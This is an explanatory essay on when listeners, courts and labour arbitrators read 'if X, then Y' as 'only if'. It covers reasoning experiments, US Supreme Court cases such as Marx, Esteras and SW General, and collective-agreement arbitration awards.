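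Zevakhina and Prigorkina (2021), in *Conditional Perfection in promises and threats*, tested whether the size of an incentive also affects how often people read "if" as "only if". They had 148 participants read promises and threats in Russian, with large or small incentives. After each one, participants answered a question of the form "Would you infer from this that if Anna doesn't do it, Boris won't either?" Larger incentives did not significantly change how often people said "yes", and overall it did not matter whether the sentence was a promise or a threat. A second experiment, with 71 participants, again found no effect of incentive. Putting the "if" clause last made people slower to answer but no less likely to draw the inference.

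The lack of an incentive effect makes sense if the inference depends on believing that the speaker has mentioned every way to get the reward. Someone who might win a car has more at stake than someone who might win five dollars, but no more reason to believe this. However, some of the test sentences would have produced a "yes" on almost any reading of "if". In one, Boris says, "If you find my watch, I will give it to you for keeps." If Anna does not find the watch, it is presumably still lost, so Boris cannot give it to her.

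Among the threats, people were less willing to draw the inference when the speaker threatened to withhold something, as in "If you make noise, I won't read to you." Inferring that the speaker *will* read if the child stays quiet commits the speaker to doing something, whereas the negative inference from an ordinary threat only commits the speaker to leaving the child alone. The promises showed no such difference, so a reluctance to infer commitments cannot be the whole explanation.

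### Which reading comes first

If the "only if" reading is an implicature, like reading "some" as "some but not all", one might expect listeners to work out the literal meaning first and then add to it, which should take time and effort. In *Already Perfect*, Evcen and Barner compared that prediction with the reverse, that listeners start from "only if" and return to the literal meaning when the context requires it.

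Participants read a sentence and judged whether a picture matched it. In the critical pictures, X was false but Y was true. For the lawn sentence, this would be a picture of a child who has not mown the lawn but has the five dollars. Participants who read "if" literally should accept the picture, and those who read it as "only if" should reject it. In the control pictures, X was true, so the answer was the same under both readings.

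Evcen and Barner ran five experiments of this kind:

- With 151 people, they compared ordinary "if" sentences with versions containing "only", which state the restriction outright.
- With 75 people, they used biscuit conditionals, like the one about pizza in the oven.
- With 72 people, they presented ordinary and biscuit conditionals together.
- With 90 people in a laboratory, they had participants remember a pattern of dots while judging the pictures. Some patterns were harder to remember than others.
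- With 45 people, they repeated the comparison without the dots.

Participants read ordinary conditionals as "only if" in about 82% of cases, and read biscuit conditionals literally in about 58%. They reached "only if" readings faster than literal ones. When they had a harder pattern to remember, they gave more "only if" readings and fewer literal ones. One would expect the opposite if the "only if" reading took extra effort.

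The biscuit result gives some reason for caution, because participants rejected the critical pictures for biscuit conditionals about 42% of the time, even though whether there is pizza in the oven doesn't depend on whether anyone is hungry. Some participants may have rejected any picture that did not show what the "if" clause described. That would be quick and easy, and distracted people might do it more, so it could also explain some of the fast "only if" answers to ordinary conditionals. But it cannot easily explain why participants rejected the pictures much more often for ordinary conditionals than for biscuit ones. Many participants must therefore have been responding to the meaning.

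Other researchers have taken the same lack of effort as evidence against the inference. Mathilde Bonnefond and colleagues measured reading times and brain activity while people read abstract arguments, such as "If there is an A, then there is a U. There is a U." Participants showed no sign of extra work on the "if" sentence. They slowed down only at "There is a U", where their brain activity suggested surprise, whether or not they went on to conclude that there was an A. The researchers concluded that people expect the next sentence to be about the "if" clause, and do not turn "if" into "if and only if". *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* sets out a related argument by Ira Noveck and colleagues, who held that truly enriching the meaning of "if" should add processing time.

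That argument works against the theory that listeners add "only if" to a literal meaning, but not against Evcen and Barner's theory that they begin with "only if". Bonnefond's studies also used only abstract sentences, as Blochowiak and colleagues point out. Their own experiments found the "only if" reading just with some realistic sentences, so results from sentences about letters may not apply to promises about lawns.

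### What does "no" mean?

Suppose an experimenter says, "If Tom mows the lawn, he gets five dollars. Tom doesn't mow the lawn. Does he get five dollars?" A participant who answers "no" may mean that Tom doesn't get the money, or only that it doesn't follow from the sentences that he does. An experimenter who counts both answers as denying the antecedent will overestimate how often people make that inference.

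Asking "Does it follow that Tom doesn't get five dollars?" removes this ambiguity, because "no" now clearly rejects the inference. But "yes" now counts as the fallacy, so people who tend to agree with questions will seem to commit it more often. Someone who thinks Tom probably gets nothing, but isn't sure, still has to choose between "yes" and "no".

The safest way to avoid the ambiguity of "no" is to offer a third answer, such as the "can't tell" button in the experiments with Mary. *Reasoning With Conditionals About Everyday and Mathematical Concepts in Primary School* describes a test in Cyprus that let children answer that "one cannot say". On everyday problems where the condition was false, they still concluded more often that Y was false than that they could not say. So the ambiguity may inflate some of the published rates, but it does not create the effect. Most of the experiments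 also tested people in only one language, although Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 313 people across four languages as part of a study of language models.

### From statements to rules

When the conditional is a rule, "no" can be ambiguous in another way. Someone asked about the rule to leave the building when the alarm rings may answer "no" to "Should you leave if it doesn't ring?" and mean either that you don't have to leave or that you must not. Adding "can't tell" as an option would not separate these readings. The question would need to offer at least "you must leave", "you may leave or stay", "you must stay" and "the rule doesn't say".

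Participants in the experiments on cards, essays, buttons and lawns judge what is true or what will happen, so the results cannot show which of these answers people would choose. If 70% of listeners infer that a child who doesn't mow the lawn won't be paid, the same share need not think that a rule about alarms forbids them to leave at other times. Even with promises, participants infer only that the speaker won't pay, not that paying would break a rule.

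In a well-known experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), students imagined that they were police officers enforcing the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Each of four cards stood for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16, and the students chose which cards to turn over to look for rule-breakers. Nearly three-quarters chose only the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If they had read the rule as a biconditional, they would also have had to check that the Coke drinker was not over 19 and that the 22-year-old was drinking beer. The result shows that people don't apply a biconditional reading to a duty when they know it would be absurd, as they do here because adults may drink Coke. They lack such knowledge when a rule is unfamiliar.

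Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse studied legal rules more directly in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022). Judges often justify interpretive canons, the maxims they use to read statutes, by saying that ordinary readers would understand the words the same way. To test this, Tobia and his colleagues gave 4,500 people in the United States, and a sample of law students, short scenarios in which various canons would apply. They found support for some canons, and concluded that ordinary people often interpret rules less literally than the wording suggests.

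That general tendency doesn't determine how people read a conditional permission, because readers can add either restrictions or exceptions that the wording doesn't state. Readers of the disabled parking notice may infer a ban on everyone else, and some may accept that ban but assume it doesn't apply to an ambulance.

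## Court decisions on what a stated condition excludes

Lawyers who want a court to treat a list or a condition as complete often cite the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that expressing one thing excludes others of its kind. Judges use it as a guide to what drafters meant, but canons of this kind "may give way if context points toward a contrary meaning", as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Statutory Interpretation*.

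Chief Justice John Roberts gave an everyday example of a negative inference in the US Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. SW General, Inc.* (2017). If a zoo's sign invites visitors to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe, and someone adds a temporary sign saying that the giraffe is sick, visitors would assume that the other three are healthy. The first sign lists the animals that could have appeared on the second, and the keepers would presumably know about a sick lion and want to warn visitors.

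A conditional usually has no such list. "If X, then Y" states one condition, and the reader has to imagine what the others might have been. To apply the maxim, a court has to treat X as a list of one and decide whether the drafters meant that list to be complete.

### A debt collector's costs

Olivea Marx defaulted on a student loan and then sued the company collecting it, alleging that it had phoned her several times a day and falsely threatened to take up to half her wages. She lost, and the trial judge ordered her to pay $4,543.03 towards the company's costs, which include witness fees but not lawyers' fees. Her challenge to that order reached the US Supreme Court as *Marx v. General Revenue Corp.* (2013).

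Under Rule 54(d)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may award costs to whoever wins a lawsuit, unless a federal statute "provides otherwise". Marx had sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which has its own provision on costs. Reduced to a conditional, the dispute looks like this:

- **Rule:** If the plaintiff sued in bad faith and to harass the defendant, the court may award the defendant reasonable lawyers' fees and costs.
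- **Inference Marx wanted:** If the plaintiff did not sue in bad faith and to harass, the court may not award the defendant costs.

The judge had not found that Marx sued in bad faith, so everyone agreed that the Act itself did not authorise the award. The company relied on Rule 54 and argued that the Act did not address plaintiffs who sued in good faith. Marx, supported by the US government, argued that the Act forbade such an award without a finding of bad faith.

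The Court ruled for the company by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied a test from an earlier decision, under which a court should use the maxim only when it seems likely that Congress "considered the unnamed possibility and meant to say no to it". He doubted that Congress had done so here, partly because of how the same provision treats lawyers' fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but judges have long been able to make someone who sues in bad faith pay the other side's fees. The provision therefore only restated existing law on fees. Thomas thought it had probably done the same for costs, because otherwise Congress would have confirmed one background rule and overturned another in a single phrase.

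He also looked at the preceding sentence, which gives winning plaintiffs both fees and costs. If Congress had then mentioned only fees for defendants, plaintiffs could have argued that defendants never recover costs under the provision, even from someone who sued in bad faith. Adding "and costs" prevented that argument. Either wording would have supported some negative inference, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the inference from the wording Congress chose.

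Finally, Congress had written explicit limits into other statutes. A patent statute, for example, allows no costs "unless" the patent holder has filed a particular document. Thomas pointed out that Congress could have put "only" before the condition about bad faith.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, dissented. She read the provision as requiring a judge to find bad faith before awarding costs. If judges could award costs anyway, she argued, the whole sentence would have no effect, because they already had both powers it describes. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. Thomas replied that Marx's interpretation also left the words about fees without effect, and he cited ten other statutes that repeat what Rule 54 already allows. Sotomayor preferred an interpretation that gave half the sentence some effect to one that gave the whole sentence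 none.

This is the same argument as the one about the parking notice, except that here everyone agreed that judges already had the power to award costs under Rule 54. The majority answered that a permission can also serve to remove doubt. Sotomayor's argument about redundancy seems stronger. Thomas's ten statutes mostly let a court award costs to the winner without any special condition. They show that Congress often repeats the general rule, but not that it often repeats the rule for one kind of case without meaning to change it for the others.

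Sotomayor also gave an everyday example. The label on a medicine reads "take twice a day unless otherwise directed", and a doctor advises the patient to take it "in the morning". The patient will take it once a day, although a second dose in the evening would not contradict the advice. Thomas accepted that advice understood this way would override the label, but denied that the Act was comparable.

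On von Fintel's account, conditionals answer questions, so the disagreement may be about which question Congress was answering. The doctor is answering the question of when to take the medicine, and patients expect a complete answer. If Congress was answering "When may a winning defendant recover costs?", then bad faith looks like a complete answer too. If it was answering "What can a court do about people who sue to harass debt collectors?", it had no reason to mention honest plaintiffs. The company said that Congress wanted to deter nuisance lawsuits, which fits the second question. The government said that Congress relied on consumers to enforce the Act and would not have wanted the risk of costs to discourage them, which fits the first. Thomas replied that judges can take a plaintiff's poverty into account before awarding costs.

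### Other conditions

Sotomayor pointed out that the Supreme Court had drawn the inference in a similar case, *Cooper Industries v. Aviall Services* (2004), in an opinion by Thomas himself. A federal environmental law provides that a person "may seek contribution" (a share of the clean-up bill from others responsible) during certain civil actions. This means that a person may seek contribution if there is such an action, and the Court inferred that a person may not seek it under that provision if there is no such action. It rejected the argument that the word "may" made such an action just one of several occasions for seeking contribution.

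The wording resembles the provision in *Marx* because both attach a "may" to one circumstance and neither contains "only". One possible difference is that judges could already award costs under Rule 54, whereas a company that wants contribution needs a law granting that right. If a provision is the only source of a power, the power exists only in the circumstances the provision covers, whether or not the drafters thought about others.

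The background rule was even less favourable to the people who brought *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), a case about immigration detention. One part of the statute requires officials to detain certain people who are seeking admission to the United States, but allows temporary release "for urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit". The detainees wanted periodic hearings at which they could seek release on bond. According to Justia's summary of *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), the Supreme Court reasoned as follows:

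- **Rule:** If there are urgent humanitarian reasons or a significant public benefit, officials may release a detainee.
- **Inference:** If there are no such reasons, they may not.

A separate section, covering another group of detainees, allows release "only if" certain conditions hold, so the Court could rely on the wording there. A lawyer could have argued from that contrast, as Thomas did from the patent statute in *Marx*, that Congress writes "only if" when it means "only if". But the permission in *Jennings* was an exception to a duty to detain, so the duty would apply to everyone outside the exception even without a negative inference. The inference mattered because it prevented courts from adding further exceptions. It settled only what the statute allowed, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the Constitution required more.

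Contracts between builders and subcontractors raise the same problem. In *Thos. J. Dyer Co. v. Bishop International Engineering Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1962, the contract provided that no part of the subcontractor's price was due until five days after the owner paid the builder. The owner became insolvent before paying in full.

- **Rule:** If the owner pays the builder, the builder must pay the subcontractor five days later.
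- **Inference the builder wanted:** If the owner does not pay, the builder need not pay either.

The court rejected the inference and read the clause as fixing when the builder had to pay, not whether, even though "not due until" is closer to "only if" than to a plain "if". Builders normally bear the risk that an owner will run out of money, and the court thought that a contract shifting this risk to a subcontractor should make that intention clear in an express condition. American construction lawyers now distinguish "pay-when-paid" clauses, which set a time, from "pay-if-paid" clauses, which shift the risk and whose name uses "if" to mean "only if".

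### Lists and recognised groups

Mario Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972. Chevron twice offered him a job and twice withdrew the offer after medical examinations showed liver damage that its doctors said the refinery's toxins would worsen. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act lets employers set standards that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and adds that these "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger others in the workplace. A federal agency had issued a regulation extending this to workers who would endanger themselves. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the court had to decide whether the Act ruled out that regulation.

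- **Rule:** If a worker would endanger others in the workplace, the employer may refuse to hire the worker.
- **Inference Echazabal wanted:** If a worker would endanger only himself, the employer may not refuse on that ground.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the inference, and Justice David Souter gave three reasons. One was that the phrase "may include" introduces an example, which suggests that there may be others. Another was that the inference had no obvious limit. If mentioning danger to others *in the workplace* excluded every other danger, a meat packer could not have turned away Typhoid Mary, a cook who infected many of the people she fed, because the people at risk would have been its customers.

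The remaining strike matters most for telling lists from conditions. Souter said that the maxim depends on a group of two or more things that readers expect to find together, so that they notice when one is left out. Echazabal's best evidence of such a group was that the agency's regulation under an earlier disability law had mentioned both danger to others and danger to self. But three other government departments had written regulations under the same law without mentioning danger to self. Congress had also reused the earlier law's wording, knowing how the agency interpreted it, and might have expected the agency to interpret it the same way again.

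Souter concluded that Congress had left the question open and that the agency could answer it, not that the Act required employers to have this defence. This is the silent reading, under which another authority decides the case that the rule does not mention.

In the US Supreme Court's *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the recognised group was an explicit list of ten factors that federal judges must consider when sentencing someone. One is retribution, which covers the seriousness of the offence, respect for the law and just punishment. Many people serve a period of supervised release after prison, and a judge may send them back for breaking its conditions "after considering" eight of the ten factors. The two omitted factors are retribution and the kinds of sentences available.

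Edgardo Esteras had served twelve months for a drug offence and was three years into his supervised release when police arrested him over alleged domestic violence. The judge found that he had broken his conditions, remarked that his earlier drug sentences had been "rather lenient", and imposed 24 months in prison, partly to promote respect for the law. The legal question was whether she could consider that purpose when choosing the sentence.

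- **Rule:** If a factor is on the list, the judge must consider it before revoking supervised release.
- **Not-required reading:** If a factor is not on the list, the judge need not consider it, but may.
- **Forbidden reading:** If a factor is not on the list, the judge may not consider it.

Seven justices read the omission of retribution as a bar on considering it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Congress had started from a known set of ten factors and included nearly all of them, which made the omission conspicuous. Neighbouring provisions on prison, fines and probation refer judges to the whole set, so Congress had left out retribution only for supervised release. The omission also made sense because the Court had previously described supervised release as a way to help people return to society, not as a substitute for prison.

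Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the list was complete, but thought it listed everything judges must consider, not everything they may consider. If he told his law clerks on Monday to finish memos on six of the next twelve cases by the end of the week, they would infer that the other six could wait, but not that they were forbidden to finish a seventh. A longer list does not change this, since visitors to Washington with a long list of sights they must see would not think they had to look away from anything else.

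Alito is right that completeness alone does not take a reader from "not required" to "forbidden". Barrett's best reply was that it might in this case, because adding a consideration to a decision leaves less weight for the rest and may change the result, whereas finishing an extra memo does not undo the other six. She imagined a judge who asks a clerk for a recommendation after considering a statute's text, its context and structure, and relevant precedent. These all point one way, but the clerk then reads some social science and recommends the opposite. Barrett did not think this clerk had followed instructions. Alito thought a clerk might well have done so, especially one who knew that the judge found other material relevant.

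Barrett also asked why Congress would have bothered to leave retribution out if the omission meant only that judges were not required to consider it. The government accepted that a judge can "consider" a listed factor and give it no weight. Judges would therefore have to consider eight factors but could give them no weight, and could consider retribution if they liked. Barrett saw almost no difference between how judges could treat the listed factors and how they could treat retribution.

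Even with the statute read as a prohibition, the justices disagreed about how much it forbids. The majority ruled out retribution for the original crime and left open whether a judge may punish the breach of supervised release itself. Sotomayor would have excluded retribution of any kind. Alito doubted that judges could separate the nature of an offence, which they must consider, from its seriousness, which they may no longer consider. Barrett answered that a judge may treat a violent crime as evidence that the public needs protection, but not as a reason why the person deserves more punishment.

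### "Even if" is not "only if"

In *SW General*, one side treated a cross-reference as a list. When a senior US government post that requires Senate approval falls vacant, subsection (a)(1) of the relevant statute makes the "first assistant" to the post its temporary holder. Subsections (a)(2) and (a)(3) let the president choose certain other officials instead. Another subsection provides, with some exceptions, that a person may not serve as the temporary holder if the president has nominated that person for the permanent job. It begins "Notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)".

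President Obama made Lafe Solomon, a senior employee, temporary general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, and later nominated him for the permanent post. An ambulance company facing a complaint from Solomon's office argued that the nomination barred him from continuing to serve in the temporary role. The Board replied that the ban mentions only the subsection on first assistants, so it does not apply to people the president chose under the other two subsections.

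- **Rule:** If the president has nominated a person for the permanent post, that person may not serve temporarily, notwithstanding the subsection on first assistants.
- **Inference the Board wanted:** If the person is not serving as a first assistant under that subsection, the ban does not apply.

The Supreme Court rejected the inference by six votes to two. Roberts explained that "notwithstanding" shows which provision prevails when two conflict. The statute had to mention subsection (a)(1) because that subsection provides that the first assistant "shall perform" the job, which conflicts with a rule that a nominee "may not" do so. The other subsections provide only that the president "may direct" someone to serve, so they do not conflict with the rule in the same way.

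He compared the clause to an announcement by a radio station that plays hits from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The station says that, notwithstanding the hits from the 1960s, it does not play British bands. Listeners would not expect to hear British bands from the 1970s either. In both the clause and the announcement, "notwithstanding" works like "even if", so a nominee may not serve even if the nominee is the first assistant. The Board was in effect reading "even if" as "only if".

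Two government offices had also published guidance with the same interpretation, and three presidents had nominated 112 people who were already serving temporarily under the other two subsections. Roberts gave this little weight, because the guidance contained no analysis and the Senate might not have noticed the problem. Still, this history shows that government lawyers can draw a mistaken negative inference for years before a court corrects them.

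### The rule that would apply anyway

Courts say the maxim depends on what the drafters had in mind, but judges rarely have direct evidence of whether legislators considered a case they didn't mention. Judges instead check whether the text omits a member of a recognised group, or whether the wording would be pointless without the inference. These tests can give different results. In *Marx*, the provision looked rather pointless without the inference, but there was no established list of conditions from which Congress had chosen bad faith.

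The background rule better explains the results. The table compares each decision with the rule that would have applied without the disputed wording.

| Case | Disputed wording | Without that wording | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marx* | Judge may award costs if the plaintiff sued in bad faith | Judge may award costs to the winner | Judge may award costs without bad faith |
| *Jennings* | Officials may release for humanitarian or public-benefit reasons | Officials must detain | No release for other reasons |
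| *Dyer* | Price not due until the owner pays the builder | Builder must pay for the work | Builder must pay even if the owner doesn't |
| *Echazabal* | Standards may include not endangering others | Employers may set job-related standards | Standards may also cover danger to self |
| *SW General* | Ban applies notwithstanding the rule on first assistants | Ban applies to every nominee | Ban applies to every nominee |
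| *Esteras* | Judge must consider eight listed factors | Judges have wide discretion over what to consider | Judge may not consider retribution |

In every case except *Esteras*, the court reached the answer that would have applied anyway. This is true even of *Jennings*, where the inference kept people in detention whom the statute already required officials to detain. In *Esteras*, the inference overcame a background rule that favoured the other side. That required an omission from a known list, a contrast with neighbouring provisions, a plausible reason for the omission and two earlier decisions about the same list.

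Comparing the six cases suggests that a reader of "if X, then Y" should first find out which rule would govern situations where X is false if nobody had written the conditional, and then ask what the conditional implies about them. Six cases cannot establish a general law, and judges may disagree about the background rule. Sotomayor argued in *Marx* that the traditional rule on costs had always given way when Congress wrote a different one, so there was no strong presumption for the Act to overcome.

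### Is the maxim applied selectively?

A maxim that courts can set aside because of context can seem to support whatever result a judge prefers. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn made this criticism of interpretive canons in general in 1950 by pairing each with another that pointed the opposite way. He paired *expressio unius* with the principle that drafters may mention some cases as examples. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, observed that courts read "if" as "if and only if" about as often as they decline to. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Supreme Court "not infrequently" biases the outcome by ranking such canons below presumptions that favour particular results.

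The Court's treatment of the missing word "only" gives the critics some support. In *Marx*, Thomas treated the word's absence as evidence against the inference. In *SW General*, Roberts similarly noted that Congress could easily have chosen clearer words if it had meant what the Board claimed. When the government made the same argument in *Esteras*, Barrett replied that a clearer statute is always easy to imagine once a dispute has begun, and that courts cannot demand perfect drafting. Roberts and Thomas were in the majority in all three cases.

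Barrett's reply is sounder, and it applies equally to *Marx*. Congress could have written that a court may award costs "only" on a finding of bad faith, but it could also have written that nothing in the Act limits Rule 54. It wrote neither, and the absence of one is no better evidence than the absence of the other. Such an absence is useful evidence only if the drafters usually included one of these statements, which is why the patent statute supported Thomas's argument more than the mere fact that Congress could have written "only".

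Defenders of the maxim can answer that its uneven use is to be expected, since ordinary listeners also infer "only if" in some situations and not in others. Judges would misread many statutes if a rule required them always to draw the inference, or never to draw it. A reader who notices that an item is missing from a familiar list is reasoning differently from a reader who has no list to compare. On this view, *Marx* and *Esteras* came out differently because Congress had a list of ten factors to choose from in *Esteras* and nothing similar in *Marx*.

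That answer justifies a flexible maxim, but the results are still hard to predict, in part because someone drafting a rule cannot know which judges will interpret it. Alito quoted a warning from *Reading Law*, a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, that judges must apply the maxim "with great caution" because so much depends on context. Judges who share that caution can still differ over how much context they need. Sotomayor accepted the disputed inference in *Marx*, *SW General* and *Esteras*, while Alito voted against it each time.

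These decisions also cannot show how often judges, or anyone else, read "if" as "only if". People seldom go to court over a condition that both sides understand the same way, and the Supreme Court often chooses cases because lower courts have disagreed. Before *Esteras*, for example, four federal appeals courts had allowed judges to consider retribution, three had forbidden it and two had taken positions in between.

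## Disputes between unions and employers over what an agreement does not say

A collective agreement is a contract in which an employer and a union set pay, hours and other conditions for a group of employees, called the bargaining unit. In the United States and Canada, a union that thinks the employer has broken the agreement files a complaint called a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, the union can usually take it to an arbitrator, a private judge they choose together, whose decision is called an award.

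Collective agreements leave a lot out, because negotiators cannot foresee every new machine and sometimes keep a clause vague on purpose to get the contract signed. By the time an arbitrator hears the case, the employer has already changed the shift or dismissed the worker, and the arbitrator has to decide whether the agreement allowed it. The silent reading, on which the rule leaves the case open, is only a first step, so the arbitrator also needs a background rule for cases the agreement does not cover. There are two main candidates.

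### Reserved rights and implied obligations

Before its workers unionize, an employer can run the workplace as it likes within the law. Under the reserved rights theory, it keeps all of that authority except what the agreement takes away. Jeffrey Jacobs, a Minnesota arbitrator, writes that many of his colleagues, perhaps most, start from this theory. Unions often object that nothing in the contract allows what the employer did. In *What's This Mean?*, Jacobs (2024) replies that in many cases this has "the argument backwards", because the question is whether the contract prohibits the action.

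Reserved rights works like the rule that private people may do whatever the law does not forbid, so drafters do not have to list everything the employer may do. The stronger argument for it is that the union had a chance to bargain for each restriction in the agreement, and if an arbitrator adds another, the union gets it without giving anything up in return.

Some agreements explicitly let management do anything they do not prohibit. At ExxonMobil's site in Baton Rouge, the company could perform any function of management "so long as it does not violate any express provision" of the agreement. When it cut two and a half posts in 2002, the union relied on a section requiring both sides to exercise their rights reasonably and in good faith. Judge Priscilla Owen (2011), in *Paper, Allied-Industrial Chemical and Energy Workers International Union v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, held that the company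 did not have to arbitrate. If that section were enough, she reasoned, the union could get any management decision before an arbitrator by calling it unreasonable. But the section was an express provision, so even a clause like ExxonMobil's leaves room to argue about which provisions limit management.

The rival theory is that an agreement limits management through implied obligations as well as express terms. St. Antoine (2005), in *The Common Law of the Workplace*, a guide by members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, supports this theory with a strong example. Suppose an agreement covers seniority and has a grievance procedure but does not expressly require just cause for dismissal. On a strict reserved rights theory, the employer could dismiss its longest-serving employee for no reason, and seniority would be worth very little. Most arbitrators would infer a requirement of just cause.

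It is harder to tell where such inferences should stop. A union can argue that contracting out its members' work also makes their seniority worthless, and arbitrators disagree widely about this argument. An implied limit on the employer is more convincing when a written promise would mean almost nothing without it than when it would only make the promise more valuable.

Most arbitrators combine the two theories, and the subject of the dispute affects which one they favour. According to St. Antoine, they tend to leave prices and production methods to the employer but require it to negotiate before introducing drug tests or banning smoking. An employer that wins in arbitration may still have broken a separate legal duty to bargain with the union, because the arbitrator usually decides only what the agreement permits.

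### When the union wants the list to be complete

Jacobs describes a contract or policy that lists theft, deliberate destruction of company property, falsification of records and assault as grounds for immediate discharge. The list implies that an employer may not immediately discharge someone for anything else, an inference for which lawyers would cite *expressio unius*.

This is puzzling on a pure reserved rights theory, since an employer would need no permission to dismiss a thief. The list makes sense as an exception to progressive discipline, under which the employer starts with lighter penalties, such as warnings. The ordinary procedure applies to offences not on the list, so an employee who is always late can still be dismissed, but only after the lighter penalties. Adding "other serious offences" would make the list open-ended, though Jacobs thinks that even this might not cover repeated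 lateness, because arbitrators usually limit such phrases to offences that resemble the listed ones.

In *St. Michael's Hospital v. Ontario Nurses' Association* (2013), the employer posted three temporary positions. The agreement described the circumstances in which a temporary vacancy existed, and the union argued that the posted positions fit none of them. The arbitrator inferred that the parties had "intentionally excluded other circumstances not so identified". A later Canadian decision, *Edwards v. Treasury Board* (2019), quotes this reasoning, and the legal research company Alexi's *Does a union have a valid claim to arbitrator* reproduces the passage.

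The union objected that the agreement did not provide for these vacancies, which is close to the argument Jacobs calls backwards. The objection had a better chance than most such arguments because the agreement contained a list. The inference is easiest to defend if the agreement otherwise treated vacancies as permanent, because the list would then be an exception, like the list of offences. If the agreement did not, applying the maxim took away a freedom that the hospital would have had under reserved rights.

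The law firm Mathews Dinsdale's *Transfer Outside the Bargaining Unit* summarises another Ontario case, in which the arbitrator went further. A clause dealt with applications for vacancies from nurses in the bargaining unit or the union's other unit at the hospital. The hospital considered an application from a nurse who was temporarily working outside both. The arbitrator held that the clause gave her no right to apply, and also that the hospital had broken the agreement by considering her application.

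The first conclusion, that the hospital could have turned her application away, is the not-required reading. The second is the forbidden reading, and it needs a further reason. One possible reason is that applicants compete for the same job, so considering an outsider reduces the chances of the nurses the clause protects.

### When the employer wants the same inference

Three years before the dispute over temporary vacancies, the same union complained that the same hospital had not offered retirement or separation allowances to nurses facing a layoff. The law-firm bulletin *Arbitrator rules on nurses' collective agreement* reports that arbitrator Frank Reilly dismissed the grievance in April 2010 because the benefits depended on the reason for the layoff. This time the hospital benefited from a stated condition. The ruling meant only that it did not have to offer the allowances, which would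 also have been true if the agreement had never mentioned them.

In 2022, Jacobs decided a dispute at Kemps Foods over the word "to". One department worked four ten-hour days a week, and the company wanted to move it to five eight-hour days, like the rest of the plant. The agreement required mutual agreement for "any change to" a schedule of four ten-hour days. The union thought this covered any change in the existing schedule, while the company thought it covered only a switch to four ten-hour days from another schedule.

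Jacobs ruled for the company. The rest of the clause described what should happen if the company wanted to introduce ten-hour days, and the two sides had met and agreed when the department first switched from eight-hour days to ten. These are good reasons to think that introducing ten-hour days required the union's agreement, but they don't show that the company could abandon them without it. Under reserved rights, the company did not need to show this, because it could make the change alone once Jacobs had decided that the clause did not apply.

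The Second Circuit applied the maxim against a union in *Cornell University v. UAW Local 2300* (1991). Cornell had rejected several union proposals during negotiations, including one for a joint committee on health insurance, but the two sides later put them into a letter of understanding. When Cornell announced changes to its health plan in 1989, the union sought arbitration, complaining that the university had ignored the committee. The agreement allowed arbitration of any matter involving "the interpretation or application of this Agreement", but the letter did not mention arbitration. The court held that by specifying which disputes could go to arbitration, the parties had excluded others, including this one.

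The union pointed out that American courts presume a dispute can go to arbitration unless the parties have excluded it. Cornell could answer that arbitration depends on consent, so nobody has to arbitrate a dispute that falls outside the agreement. Which rule applies depends on whether the letter was part of the agreement, and a later court cited the case as holding that it was separate. That is a better reason for the result than the maxim, because "Any matter involving the interpretation or application of this Agreement" is a general description and gives readers no familiar set of items in which they could notice a gap.

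The Fifth Circuit had drawn a similar inference about ExxonMobil's Baton Rouge employees in 2002. The agreement gave non-probationary employees a right to arbitrate their dismissal, and the court inferred that probationary employees had no such right. The agreement also let the company dismiss probationary employees "at will", so the inference was much safer there than in *Cornell*.

| Stated condition | Who gained from the negative inference | Position if the clause did not exist |
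|---|---|---|
| Listed offences allow immediate discharge | Union | Progressive discipline applies |
| Listed circumstances create a temporary vacancy | Union | Employer probably decides |
| Certain layoffs bring extra allowances | Employer | Employer owes no allowances |
| Switching to ten-hour days needs agreement | Employer | Employer sets schedules |
| Disputes about the agreement go to arbitration | Employer | No duty to arbitrate |

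The inference succeeded in each of these examples, but the employers only wanted to keep a freedom they would have had without the clause. A union usually wants a limit that would not otherwise exist, so it needs more evidence that the list is complete. The list of offences is an exception because the union already has the protection of progressive discipline and only has to stop the employer from adding to the exceptions.

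A union can sometimes overcome reserved rights by arguing that specific language prevails over general language. At Progress Castings, the agreement let the company adjust the standard work week to meet the needs of the business, but a letter let employees hired before June 1998 choose eight-hour or ten-hour shifts. Jacobs ruled in 2008 that the letter prevailed. This argument works less well for a negative inference. A list of temporary vacancies is specific about the vacancies it includes, but the parties disagree about whether it affects the others at all.

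### What the two sides said while bargaining

St. Antoine reports that most arbitrators give Latin maxims little weight, and that a party can rebut *expressio unius* with evidence that the list was not meant to be complete. The negotiations are a good source of such evidence because the people who took part, unlike legislators, can often testify at the hearing. The relevant statements are those the two sides made to each other, since neither is bound by what its opponent privately believed or told its own members.

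An earlier contract covering police officers in Missoula, Montana, required a supervisor's approval for time off connected with a physical abilities test. In the next negotiations, the two sides agreed that officers would no longer need approval and deleted the requirement, but kept it for other types of leave. Jacobs ruled in 2021 that officers could take the time without approval. He thinks the result would very likely have been different without the bargaining history. An arbitrator who saw only the final text might well have concluded that the employer had kept its usual control over leave.

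Bargaining history can also favour the employer. The State of Iowa agreed to study the pay of certain jobs, but the contract did not require it to act on the results. The study rated the disputed job more highly, and the union demanded a raise. Jacobs denied the grievance in 2009, partly because the State had made clear during negotiations that it would not increase the pay.

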